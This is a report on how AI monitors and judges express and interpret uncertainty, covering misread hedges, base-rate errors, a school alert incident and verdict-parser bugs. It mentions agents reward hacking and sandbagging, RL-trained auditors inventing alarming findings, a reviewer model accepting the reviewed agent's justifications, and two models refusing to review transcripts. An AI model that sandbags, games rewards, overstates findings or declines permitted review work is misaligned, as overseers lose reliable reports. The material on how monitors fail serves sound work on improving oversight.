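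The choice of human baseline matters most for "possible". People put it at 46% in the averages that Duan and colleagues compiled, compared with 37% in the other baseline. Using the higher figure would reduce the gap between models and people from 14 points to five. The two baselines nearly agree on "likely" and "unlikely".

The prompts had some effect on the results. Tang and colleagues asked for the model's own estimate of the chance, so its answer could reflect its view of the claim as well as the meaning of the probability word. This hardly matters for a sentence about whether a local concert sells out. But one of their longer passages was about whether the moon landing was a hoax, and a model could answer "close to zero" for every probability word there even if it interpreted the words correctly. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese had a bigger effect on one phrase, moving the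 median for "we doubt" by 40 points for GPT-4 and 65 for GPT-3.5. The usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", so the translation may have reversed the phrase's meaning.

One difference between models and people is how they treat opposites. For people, the average values of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%, but for the 19 models they add up to about 96%, so models treat "likely benign" and "sabotage is unlikely" as nearly interchangeable. By the human averages from Duan and colleagues, "likely benign" leaves about a 35% chance of sabotage, while "sabotage is unlikely" means about 20%. A model that rewords the first phrase as the second while summarising a case would therefore lower a human reader's estimate by 15 points.

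Asking for an explanation doesn't reliably improve how a model reads probability words. When Petridis and colleagues asked for a few sentences of reasoning with each number, most models became more consistent with themselves but disagreed more with one another. Two small models also made new mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale and once gave "impossible" a 90% chance. In several trials, gpt-oss-20b estimated how likely anyone was to type the text of the prompt, and so gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%.

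### When the reader has its own opinion

A model that reads a monitor's note may have its own estimate of whether the note's claim is true. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether such estimates affect how models read other people's hedges. They wrote sentences of the form "Maria believes it is likely that ..." and asked how probable Maria thought the statement was. Some statements were impossible to check, such as one about her boss having two pets. Others were true or false statements of general knowledge, such as one about the capital of Peru.

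For the uncheckable statements, seven of the ten models turned the 14 expressions into numbers much as a comparison group of 94 people did. For the general-knowledge statements, the models' answers depended on whether the statement was true, although the question was only about what Maria believed. The models gave the same word a higher probability when they judged the statement true than when they didn't. People showed this bias too, but much less.

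The bias can also affect summaries. Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable", and asked for headlines. For the passage on human activity and climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. For the passage claiming that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". A summary should report how sure its source was, so the two headlines should have expressed the same certainty, even though many readers will prefer the second as it is because the vaccination claim is false.

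Later researchers have mostly designed around this bias instead of measuring it again. Petridis and colleagues removed the speaker and the statement, which is one reason their models' answers look so much like people's. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses several models to score how confident a sentence sounds, from 0 to 100. The prompt includes human ratings of common hedges and an instruction to ignore any outside information about the claim. Averaging the scores evens out the models' individual quirks, but it won't remove a bias they all share, and most models probably treat sabotage by an AI agent as rare.

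### From a number to a word and back

A model that writes a verdict has to do the reverse and turn an estimate into a word. Petridis and colleagues tested both directions. They picked numbers between 0 and 100, asked each model for a word or short phrase to describe each number, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase stood for. A model that always answered 50 would miss the original number by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 missed by 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15. Four small models missed by more than 25, and one of them, Mistral-7B, gave answers that were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

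Some of this error is unavoidable, because a model with few phrases has to use each one for a range of numbers. If it ends up with k different numbers, its average error is at least 25/k points. GPT-5.5 ended up with 15, which gives a minimum of about 1.7 points, so more than half of its error came from inconsistency or a poor choice of phrases.

Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a harder version of the task, in which it had to work out the probability from data. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and asked whether the next specimen was "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not" going to be below 99. GPT-4 did better than chance on all four measures of consistency. One measure checked whether its wording ever moved in the wrong direction as the event became more probable, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect on it, but only because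 it tended to choose the same word every time. Asking it to reason step by step helped on just one measure.

Petridis and colleagues warn that people who read "unlikely" in a model's answer will take the model's probability estimate to be lower than it is, because models attach higher numbers to the word than people do. (They also suspected that this gap was larger for negative words than for positive ones, but the difference was only about two points, was borderline significant, and lost significance when models explained their answers.) The warning assumes that a model writes "unlikely" when its estimate matches the number it gives for the word in a test, and research on how models use hedges in their answers casts doubt on that.

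### Whether hedges track a model's confidence

A model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still be easy to interpret, as long as it always used the word at the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They had each model answer the same question several more times, and measured its confidence in a sentence from the original answer as the percentage of extra answers compatible with that sentence. They then averaged this figure over all the sentences in which the model had used a given hedge, such as "I think", and took the average as the level of confidence the hedge stood for in that model's answers to that set of questions.

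The hedges' values were fairly accurate on new questions from the same set, differing from the model's confidence in individual sentences by 8 to 16 points on average, depending on the model. When the values came from a different set of questions, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points. A company that worked out what "possibly" means in its monitor's verdicts on coding sessions couldn't safely assume that the word means the same in verdicts on customer-service sessions.

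Different hedges also stood for similar levels of confidence. Within a set of questions, the standard deviation of a model's hedge values was 8 to 29% of their average. For GPT-5 it was 16%, so if its hedges stood for 80% confidence on average, a typical hedge would be within about 13 points of that. Its hedges varied this little even though its confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from zero to 100%.

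Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge at all" as one of the expressions, and the models ranked the expressions much less consistently without it. Qwen3-32B's rankings for different sets of questions had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order, but this dropped to 0.27 when "no hedge at all" was excluded. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39. For these models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains. An official scale that separates "likely" from "very likely" would therefore give readers a distinction that the model had not reliably made.

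In the round-trip test, GPT-5 recovered a number from its own phrase with an average error of 4.6 points. Liu and Cohan also tested GPT-5, using hedge values from one set of questions to predict its confidence on another, and the average error was 26 points. The tests measure different things, but together they suggest that GPT-5 can define these words consistently without using them consistently. Larger models were more consistent across tasks than smaller ones, but their hedges were no more distinct from one another. Telling models in the prompt that they had good access to their own uncertainty made the hedges even less distinct in all four models that Liu and Cohan tried it on.

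These results are from question answering, with at most one hedge per sentence. The measure of confidence counts a model as fully confident if it gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong. For a monitor, it matters more how often verdicts with a given hedge are right.

The fitted values from Duan and colleagues are closer to that. The researchers first used the human averages to turn models' hedges into numbers, then checked whether surer-sounding answers were more often right. They usually were, but the score for GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics was 0.41, where 0.5 is chance, so its surer-sounding answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. Fitting the values to the model's own record raised the score to about 0.6, which is still a weak signal. A company can fit such values only if it knows which past verdicts were right.

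Asking a model for a number doesn't guarantee a better signal either. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 gave confidence figures above 80% whether they were right or wrong, nearly always in multiples of five. Token probabilities, which a model assigns internally to the words it produces, were more often above 80% for correct answers than for wrong ones. So the token probabilities contained some information about the models' reliability that was missing from their stated confidence.

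### Whether decisions follow stated confidence

When a monitor approves or denies an action itself, as the reviewing agent in Codex does, it has to turn its confidence into a decision. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* with exam questions that models could answer or skip. A right answer scored one point, a skipped question scored zero, and a wrong answer lost λ points, a penalty stated in the prompt. By the same threshold rule as for monitors, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above λ / (1 + λ). A model should therefore answer only if it is more than 91% sure when the penalty is 10, and more than 99% sure when it is 100.

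As the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 100, the models still answered almost every question, and their stated confidence barely changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% when the penalty was 10 or more, which should have led it to skip most questions. Its decisions to answer or skip matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference to their behaviour.

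Wang and colleagues then decided for the models whether to answer, applying the formula to each model's stated confidence and skipping the question whenever the result called for it. GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, improved from −0.54 to −0.09, and GPT-5-nano's from −0.69 to almost exactly zero. The scores stayed negative partly because the stated confidence was often far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 points. Wang and colleagues describe the models as often aware of their own uncertainty, which overstates what these results show.

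A company that tells its monitor that a missed sabotage is 99 times as bad as a needless check shouldn't assume that the monitor will lower its threshold to 1%. It would be safer to ask the monitor for a probability and have software compare it with the threshold. We can't tell from the exam which way a monitor would err, because models learn during training to answer exam questions, and nobody has shown whether they have a similar tendency to approve or deny. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's decisions may follow an internal estimate that differs from the one it states.

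### Judges that mark down hedged answers

Judges also read hedges in the answers they grade. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark, EMBER, to test whether phrases like "I'm not sure, but" change a judge's verdict. In its main part, a judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. Each model answer had three versions: plain, with an expression of certainty, and with an expression of doubt. The facts were the same in all three, so the judge should have given them the same verdict.

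For correct answers written by GPT-4, the share that each judge accepted was:

| Judge | Plain answer | Answer with an expression of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

The judges were given the right answer, so the hedging gave them no useful evidence about the facts. Hedging also raised the share of wrong answers that Llama-3-8B rejected from 47% to 87%, because the model rejected hedged answers more often whether they were right or wrong. Human judges were right about 87% of the time for both plain and hedged answers, although only nine people took part. Larger judge models were generally less affected by hedging, but GPT-4o was an exception in this part of the test.

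The effect was smaller when judges chose between a right answer and a wrong one. GPT-4o picked the right answer 93.3% of the time when neither was hedged and 88.3% when only the right one was. In the paper's most dramatic result, Llama-3-70B preferred a stronger model's answers to a weaker model's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% once the stronger model hedged. This is weaker evidence of a mistake, because in some pairs both answers were right or both wrong, and a judge might reasonably prefer the more direct of two right answers.

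All five judges are now old, and the closest later tests concern other features of wording. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) added four kinds of remarks, such as appeals to authority, to otherwise identical answers. The judge's scores fell by 0.57 to 1.56 points, while human ratings moved by less than 0.3. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges that reason before answering were less affected by every bias it tested, including preferences for long answers and majority opinions. Newer reasoning judges may therefore have less trouble with hedging than GPT-4o did, but this is a guess because the paper didn't test hedging.

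### When one model reads another's verdict

A second model can misread a monitor's verdict even if both models would give the same number for every probability word. Suppose the monitor estimates a 20% chance of sabotage, having already taken into account that sabotage is rare, and describes it as "unlikely but a real possibility". The second model believes that about 1% of sessions involve sabotage. In the test by Belem and colleagues, models let their own beliefs affect their readings. If the second model does the same and settles halfway between the two figures, it will take the verdict to mean 10.5%, which counts the rarity of sabotage twice. That is below the threshold of about 17% for halting the maintenance job, so the job continues.

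The bias against hedged claims that EMBER found could make a model more or less cautious, depending on the verdict it reads. A model with this bias will discount "this is probably sabotage" and may miss a real case. It will also discount "likely benign" and may order a check that the first monitor's wording didn't seem to call for. In the case of the deleted log, ordering the check would be the right decision, but the model would have made it because of the bias.

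Companies may also use judges to grade monitors' verdicts when training or choosing monitors. A judge that marks down hedges would favour monitors that sound certain. A monitor with a well-founded estimate of a 10% chance that an activity is not benign could then score better by writing "benign" than "likely benign", and later readers could not tell from the verdict that the estimate was above zero.

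The wording of the question to the second model can reduce some of these errors. If the aim is to read the monitor's verdict rather than reassess the case, "How probable does the monitor think sabotage is?" is a better question than "How probable is sabotage?" However, Belem and colleagues asked about the speaker's view and still found the bias. According to Ballon, Kejriwal suggests that a system should ask what a vague word means, or at least show how it is interpreting the word.

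These tests can't show how well models read phrases for very small probabilities, because Petridis and colleagues accepted only whole numbers and Belem and colleagues recorded people's answers in steps of five. Ordinary English, like the intelligence scales, also has few such phrases. Duan and colleagues' list of 115 expressions has nothing between "impossible", at 0%, and "highly improbable", at about 5%, so a monitor that estimates a 1% chance of sabotage has to report the number itself.

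## Studies of people acting on hedged statements and alerts from AI

A reader can understand a hedge and still act as if it weren't there. Several experiments have tested how much hedges change what people do, but they used chatbot answers to trivia, exam or medical questions rather than a monitor's verdicts. Hall and Thompson studied AI verdicts on agents' transcripts, but they measured how often the verdicts were right, not how people responded to them. In a well-documented case at a Maryland high school, people did act on an AI alert, but the problem was the alert's status rather than a hedge.

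### Relying on an answer or looking it up

A reviewer with a hedged verdict can accept it or investigate. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave people a similar choice about hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is. Participants saw the question and only the opening words of an AI's response, such as "I think it's", then chose whether to rely on the response or look up the answer. They couldn't see the AI's answer, so they had to decide mostly from the wording.

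The researchers recruited three groups of 45 people, bilingual in English and either French, German or Japanese. Each person did 30 questions in English and 30 in their other language. When a response opened with strong wording, people relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese-English bilinguals also relied on hedged responses more in Japanese than in English. Hedging is common in Japanese, so they may have taken the hedges for a convention and discounted them.

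Rathi and colleagues multiplied these figures by the share of a model's strongly worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gave a risk of 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. They present this as evidence that a model's extra hedging in Japanese doesn't protect its users. But the calculation leaves out how often a model uses strong wording, and most of GPT-4o's certainty expressions in Japanese were weak. The study better supports the finding that a hedge can have less effect on readers when translated, which matters to any company whose reviewers read a monitor's alerts in several languages.

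The choice of phrase makes a bigger difference than the choice of language. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, lists how often people relied on an AI's answer after each of many openings, including these:

| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
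| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, so probably about 25 people judged each phrase, and the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" would be four people. The drop to almost zero is much too large to be chance. However, the phrases with the lowest figures all combine a disclaimer with "maybe", so we can't tell what effect either hedge would have alone.

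People relied on answers that began "most likely" as much as on those that began "I am sure". If a monitor writes "most likely benign" when it puts the chance of sabotage at 10%, readers might therefore treat the verdict as if it had ruled sabotage out. Earlier research cited by Rathi and colleagues found that people rely even more on plain answers than on strongly worded ones, so if someone drops the hedge when summarising a verdict, readers will probably take what remains as a confident conclusion.

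### Hedges in medical answers

In *I’m Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) let people check an AI's answers and recorded whether hedges led them to do so. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw responses from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four.

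In two of the groups, half the responses began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose at random which responses to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
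| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately, and both effects were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. Since the hedges were random, the gain in accuracy must have come from what people did once they had doubts. The gain also seems to have extended to responses with no hedge, because people who saw first-person hedges were right about 74% of the time on plain responses and 76% on hedged ones.

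Extra caution helps when an AI is wrong half the time. If a monitor's "benign" verdicts are nearly always right, extra caution would mostly lead people to recheck correct verdicts, which is worthwhile only if missed sabotage would do enough harm.

People in the first-person group searched the internet for only 34% of hedged responses and 23% of plain ones, whereas people without the AI searched for 93% of the questions. Participants said they had based 64 to 72% of their answers on reading the sources that the AI linked to, but they had clicked a link for only 31 to 35%. One said it was enough for a link's title to agree with the AI. Access logs are therefore a better way for a company to find out whether its reviewers open the evidence than asking them.

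Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters, but their evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than "it's not clear" is weak. In a direct comparison between people shown first-person hedges and people shown impersonal ones, the only significant difference was that first-person hedges made people less keen to use the system. Compared with plain responses in the same group, impersonal hedges lowered the share of responses people agreed with from 85% to 71%, while first-person hedges lowered it from 80% to 73%.

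The dislike of first-person hedges could also cause problems when a company chooses between monitors by asking reviewers which they prefer, because it may end up with the one that hedges least.

### The effect of explanation length

A longer explanation can make readers more confident in an answer without making them better at spotting mistakes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the United States each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, based on the model's explanation.

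In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers measured how often people gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, where 50% would be chance. People did so 59 to 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, did so 75 to 78% of the time, so the explanations left out much of the useful information in those probabilities.

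The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the certainty stated in the answers and the length of the explanations. Answers began with some version of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. People's confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty, as it should, but also with each step up in length. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not improve with length. It was 54% for long explanations and 57% for answers with no explanation.

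Some of the long explanations were actively unhelpful. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together. When GPT-3.5 was told to sound unsure of its correct answer, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck.

People scored so poorly in this experiment partly because the hedges were unrelated to the models' confidence. Steyvers and colleagues therefore picked out the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody in the experiment used a model whose hedges were reliable throughout, so this only simulates the effect of one. People who used such a model might learn to take hedges more seriously.

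Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make people's exam answers more accurate. They usually lacked the knowledge to do better than the AI. They chose its answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right only 33% of the time. A reviewer who doubts a monitor's note about a deleted log has an advantage over them, because the reviewer can open the backup to check.

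The models in all these experiments are old. People in 2026 are used to more accurate ones, and they probably rely on unhedged answers even more than the participants did.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a reader who gives every hedge its proper weight can go wrong by forgetting how rare misconduct is. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 sessions is bad, and that a monitor catches 98% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Over a million sessions, that gives:

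| | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 98 | 9,999 | 10,097 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 989,901 | 989,903 |

Only 98 of the 10,097 flags are right, or about 1 in 100. The base-rate error is to conclude that 98% of the monitor's flags are right because it catches 98% of bad sessions. There are so many harmless sessions that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

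If the monitor writes "almost certainly sabotage" in every flag, it will still be wrong 99 times out of 100, and the error is then in the verdict rather than in how the reviewer reads it.

The wording helps only if it differs between real and false flags. Suppose the monitor writes "clear sabotage" in half of its correct flags and 5% of its false ones. The phrase then appears in 49 real cases and about 500 false ones, so about 9% of the flags that contain it are correct, compared with 1% of all flags.

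The flags are still useful. Each one raises the probability of misconduct about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, and a company that checked only the flagged sessions, 1% of the total, would find 98% of the bad ones. At 5,000 sessions a day, reviewers would get about 50 flags daily and one real case every two days. But reviewing so many false alarms also makes the real case easier to miss.

Hall and Thompson's study, published in October 2026, shows how real auditors compare with this imaginary monitor. They ran five models, from the small GPT-5 nano to GPT-6 Astra, on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had labelled for misconduct. (Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to review the transcripts.) At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides its true capabilities.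 The sandbagging cases are less realistic, because researchers typically made them by instructing a model to sabotage a task and then editing the instructions out of its reasoning.

OpenTools' news report *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives a 98% catch rate for reward hacking and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of flags are right. That percentage depends on how common bad sessions are. An auditor with a 98% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce that ratio only if about 3% of sessions were bad. If 1 in 10,000 were bad, the same auditor would raise about 510 false alarms for every real catch.

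Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are unsuitable when it is crucial to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. How useful the estimate is also depends on the base rate. If 3% of sessions were bad, the auditor would flag about 8% of all sessions, compared with 5% if none were, and the difference would be easy to see. If 1 in 10,000 were bad, it would flag 5.009%, and an analyst would notice the difference only by knowing the false-alarm rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

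Training can also make an auditor sound surer than its evidence justifies. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained models to question other models and find hidden behaviours. When they first rewarded auditors for how concerning their findings were, or with a pass-or-fail score, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or report conclusions they hadn't established. Comparing pairs of investigations and rewarding the better one worked more reliably, but false positives stayed low only when the training included models with nothing to find. Someone reading an alarming report can't tell from it whether the auditor was trained that way.

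A second review can make flags much more reliable if its mistakes are independent of the first review's. In the example of a million sessions, a second reviewer with the same error rates would confirm 96 of the real cases and about 100 of the false alarms, so about half of the confirmed flags would be right. Two similar models would do worse, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The METR team noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and a second reviewer with the same tendency would accept the same justifications. Whoever acts on the alert also needs to see the result of the second review.

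### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police drew guns on a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who had been holding a bag of crisps. An AI system called Omnilert, which searches school camera footage for guns, had flagged him. School safety staff had already cancelled the alert.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. Omnilert raised the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, three people had reviewed and cancelled it, two from the school system's safety department and one from the county police. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

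Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Banner reported its findings. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came in a separate text, which the investigators thought someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook. The principal noticed it only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

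The principal did not need to act on the alert. Under the district's procedure, safety staff decide whether to call the police, and other staff receive notifications only for awareness. Fifteen people received this alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The district told investigators that it had trained its principals on the system before switching it on, but provided no attendance logs.

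The base rate was also a reason for caution. Omnilert had sent the district's staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. But the principal may have had some reason to trust an alert that reached the school, because Omnilert's own staff review alerts above a set threshold before passing them on, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026).

The claim became stronger as people passed it on. Omnilert had flagged something that resembled a gun, but the police responded to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The district's timeline doesn't show at which step the description changed. The reason for the original flag is also in dispute. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag, while the inspector general found that the system had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand.

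Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, reports that four students have since sued Omnilert, the school system, the county and others, filing their complaint on 17 November 2026. According to Matthews, the complaint alleges that officers ordered the students onto their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

The incident shows that a correct human review can fail to prevent harm when the original alert has already gone to someone who doesn't see the result. The same could happen with a monitor. If an alert about the deleted log goes to a whole team and a reviewer then opens the backup and clears the case, anyone who reads only the alert may still halt the maintenance job. One incident can't show how often people act on cancelled alerts, and this one doesn't show whether softer wording would have stopped the principal.

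The inspector general recommended training twice a year, a review of how many people receive alerts, and use of the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. Training alone would leave the cancellation in a separate message. A company that sends a monitor's alerts could avoid this by updating the original alert when a reviewer clears it, or by waiting for the review before notifying anyone else. Waiting is safer for people whom a false alarm would harm, but it delays the response when the alert is real.

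## Errors made by software that extracts verdicts

At Kenwood High School, people looked at the footage. But when a monitor writes thousands of verdicts a day, a parser usually turns each one into a label, and nobody reads the text unless the label requires it. Parsers make cruder mistakes than people do. They also repeat a mistake on every text that triggers it, so one faulty line of code can change the result of a whole study.

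### How a simple parser fails

Suppose a company tells its monitor to review each session and then write SAFE or UNSAFE. A hurried programmer might extract the verdict like this:

```
text = the monitor's output, in capitals
if text contains "SAFE":
    return "safe"
if text contains "UNSAFE":
    return "unsafe"
return "safe"
```

This parser returns "safe" for every input. UNSAFE contains SAFE, so the first test succeeds whichever label the monitor output. If the text contains neither word, the last line returns "safe".

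Testing for UNSAFE first would fix the overlap but would not handle negation. The software would still label "The deletion was not safe" as safe and "I found no unsafe commands" as unsafe. A programmer can add rules for "not" and "no", as CheXpert does for X-ray reports, but no list of such phrases is complete.

A label can also appear in a text without being its conclusion. A monitor might write, "This looked unsafe at first, but the backup shows a routine clean-up. SAFE." Software that takes the last label mentioned would extract the correct verdict here, but it would wrongly extract "unsafe" from "SAFE. Deleting the audit trail would have been unsafe."

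In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked two small language models trivia questions, objected to the answers, and checked whether the models stuck to them. A simple grader that searches each reply for the right answer would count "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as sticking to Mars, because the reply contains "Mars". When the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the replies instead, the label changed for 134 of 772 replies from one model and 170 of 792 from the other. The measured rate at which the models gave in rose by about 18 and 24 percentage points. The researchers checked only some of Haiku's verdicts by hand, so part of the difference may be Haiku's own error. A rise is still plausible, because a model that abandons an answer often names it while doing so.

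Parsers can also mistake text copied from the prompt for a verdict. Prompts often show the required format, such as "Verdict: SAFE/UNSAFE", and a weak model may copy that line without choosing. A parser that searches for either word will find one in the copied line.

Models sometimes reach their output limit, counted in tokens (short pieces of text), before they give a verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, asked 68 models to find security flaws in code and to put the verdict on the first line of the answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict line in 19.3% of its outputs, probably because its reasoning had used up the limit. The share fell to 0.6% at 4,096 tokens and to zero at 32,768. DeepSeek-R1 still gave no verdict line in 11% of its outputs at 4,096 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached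 even the highest limit 10% of the time. A parser that searches all of a cut-off output may take a label from the unfinished reasoning.

The last line of the pseudocode is a silent default. It turns every failure into an ordinary-looking label, so nobody can tell afterwards how often the parser failed. A more careful version has a third possible result:

```
find every line that begins "Verdict:"
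if there is exactly one, and the rest of it is exactly SAFE or UNSAFE:
    return that label
otherwise:
    return "unparsed"
```

This parser returns no verdict for the negated sentences, the echoed template and the cut-off text, but it also rejects verdicts that any person would understand. In the study of security flaws, the model Ministral-3-8B put its verdicts in bold, and the asterisks used for bold made the parser miss 14.1% of them. A version that ignored the asterisks missed 0.5%, and the model's score rose from 8.3% to 11.4%. Software can also restrict a model's output to permitted values, which prevents malformed labels but not wrong ones.

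### 190 correct and none incorrect

Aamir and Bin Adil made the overlap mistake and describe it in their September 2026 paper. Their judge had four possible verdicts: CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED (the model dropped its answer without choosing another) and UNCLEAR. In a pilot with 50 questions and four kinds of objection, the parser counted 190 correct, 0 incorrect, 10 retracted and 0 unclear. By its count, the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had also answered every question correctly before anyone objected.

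Neither result was possible. The researchers had read transcripts in which the model settled on "Venus", and a model that small doesn't get every trivia question right. It answered 46.6% of their full pool of 300 questions correctly. The parser searched for CORRECT first, and because INCORRECT contains that word, it recorded every "incorrect" verdict as "correct".

They fixed the parser by making it match whole words only and test for INCORRECT first. Whole-word matching alone separates the two labels, so the order matters only if a text contains both. Because they had saved the transcripts, they had to repeat only the grading, which took minutes, and not the hours of computing that produced the models' answers.

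Aamir and Bin Adil recommend checking a judge's results for impossible values before trusting any label. That check worked because their experiment was bound to produce some wrong answers. It would be much less useful to a company that monitors for sabotage, since "10,000 safe, 0 unsafe" is the result the company hopes for and usually roughly what it should expect. The company would do better to run sessions with planted sabotage through the whole monitoring system and check whether they trigger alerts. This would also reveal a parser that misses only one in ten "unsafe" verdicts, an error that wouldn't produce an impossible total even in a trivia experiment.

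### A lenient parser and a strict one

Researchers disagree about how hard a parser should try to find a verdict. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 small models as judges of whether a student's answer matched the right one. Their parser tries six methods in turn and stops at the first that finds something:

| Level | What the parser looks for |
|---|---|
| 1 | CORRECT or INCORRECT inside a box, the format the longer prompt asks for |
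| 2 | Either word in bold |
| 3 | A labelled verdict, such as "verdict: ..." or "my judgement: ..." |
| 4 | A response, first line or first word that is, or begins with, either word |
| 5 | A set phrase, such as "the solution is ..." or "therefore, ..." |
| 6 | The last "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text |

If a level finds several verdicts, the parser uses the last one, on the assumption that a model's final statement is its intended verdict. It labels a response "undefined" if nothing matches. The parser can therefore handle both one-word answers and long explanations, and for the best judges it found a verdict in more than 99.8% of responses.

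The sixth level accounts for "incorrect" containing "correct", but it doesn't handle "not". If a judge wrote only that the answer was "not correct", and no earlier level applied, the parser would record "correct". The first level could also accept an echoed template as a verdict. If a judge repeated the instruction to box either CORRECT or INCORRECT and then ran out of tokens, the parser would record INCORRECT, because that word comes last. Laddha and colleagues don't report either error, and both should be rare among judges that follow the format. They are more likely among the weakest judges, which makes it harder to tell whether such a judge is bad at grading or only bad at formatting.

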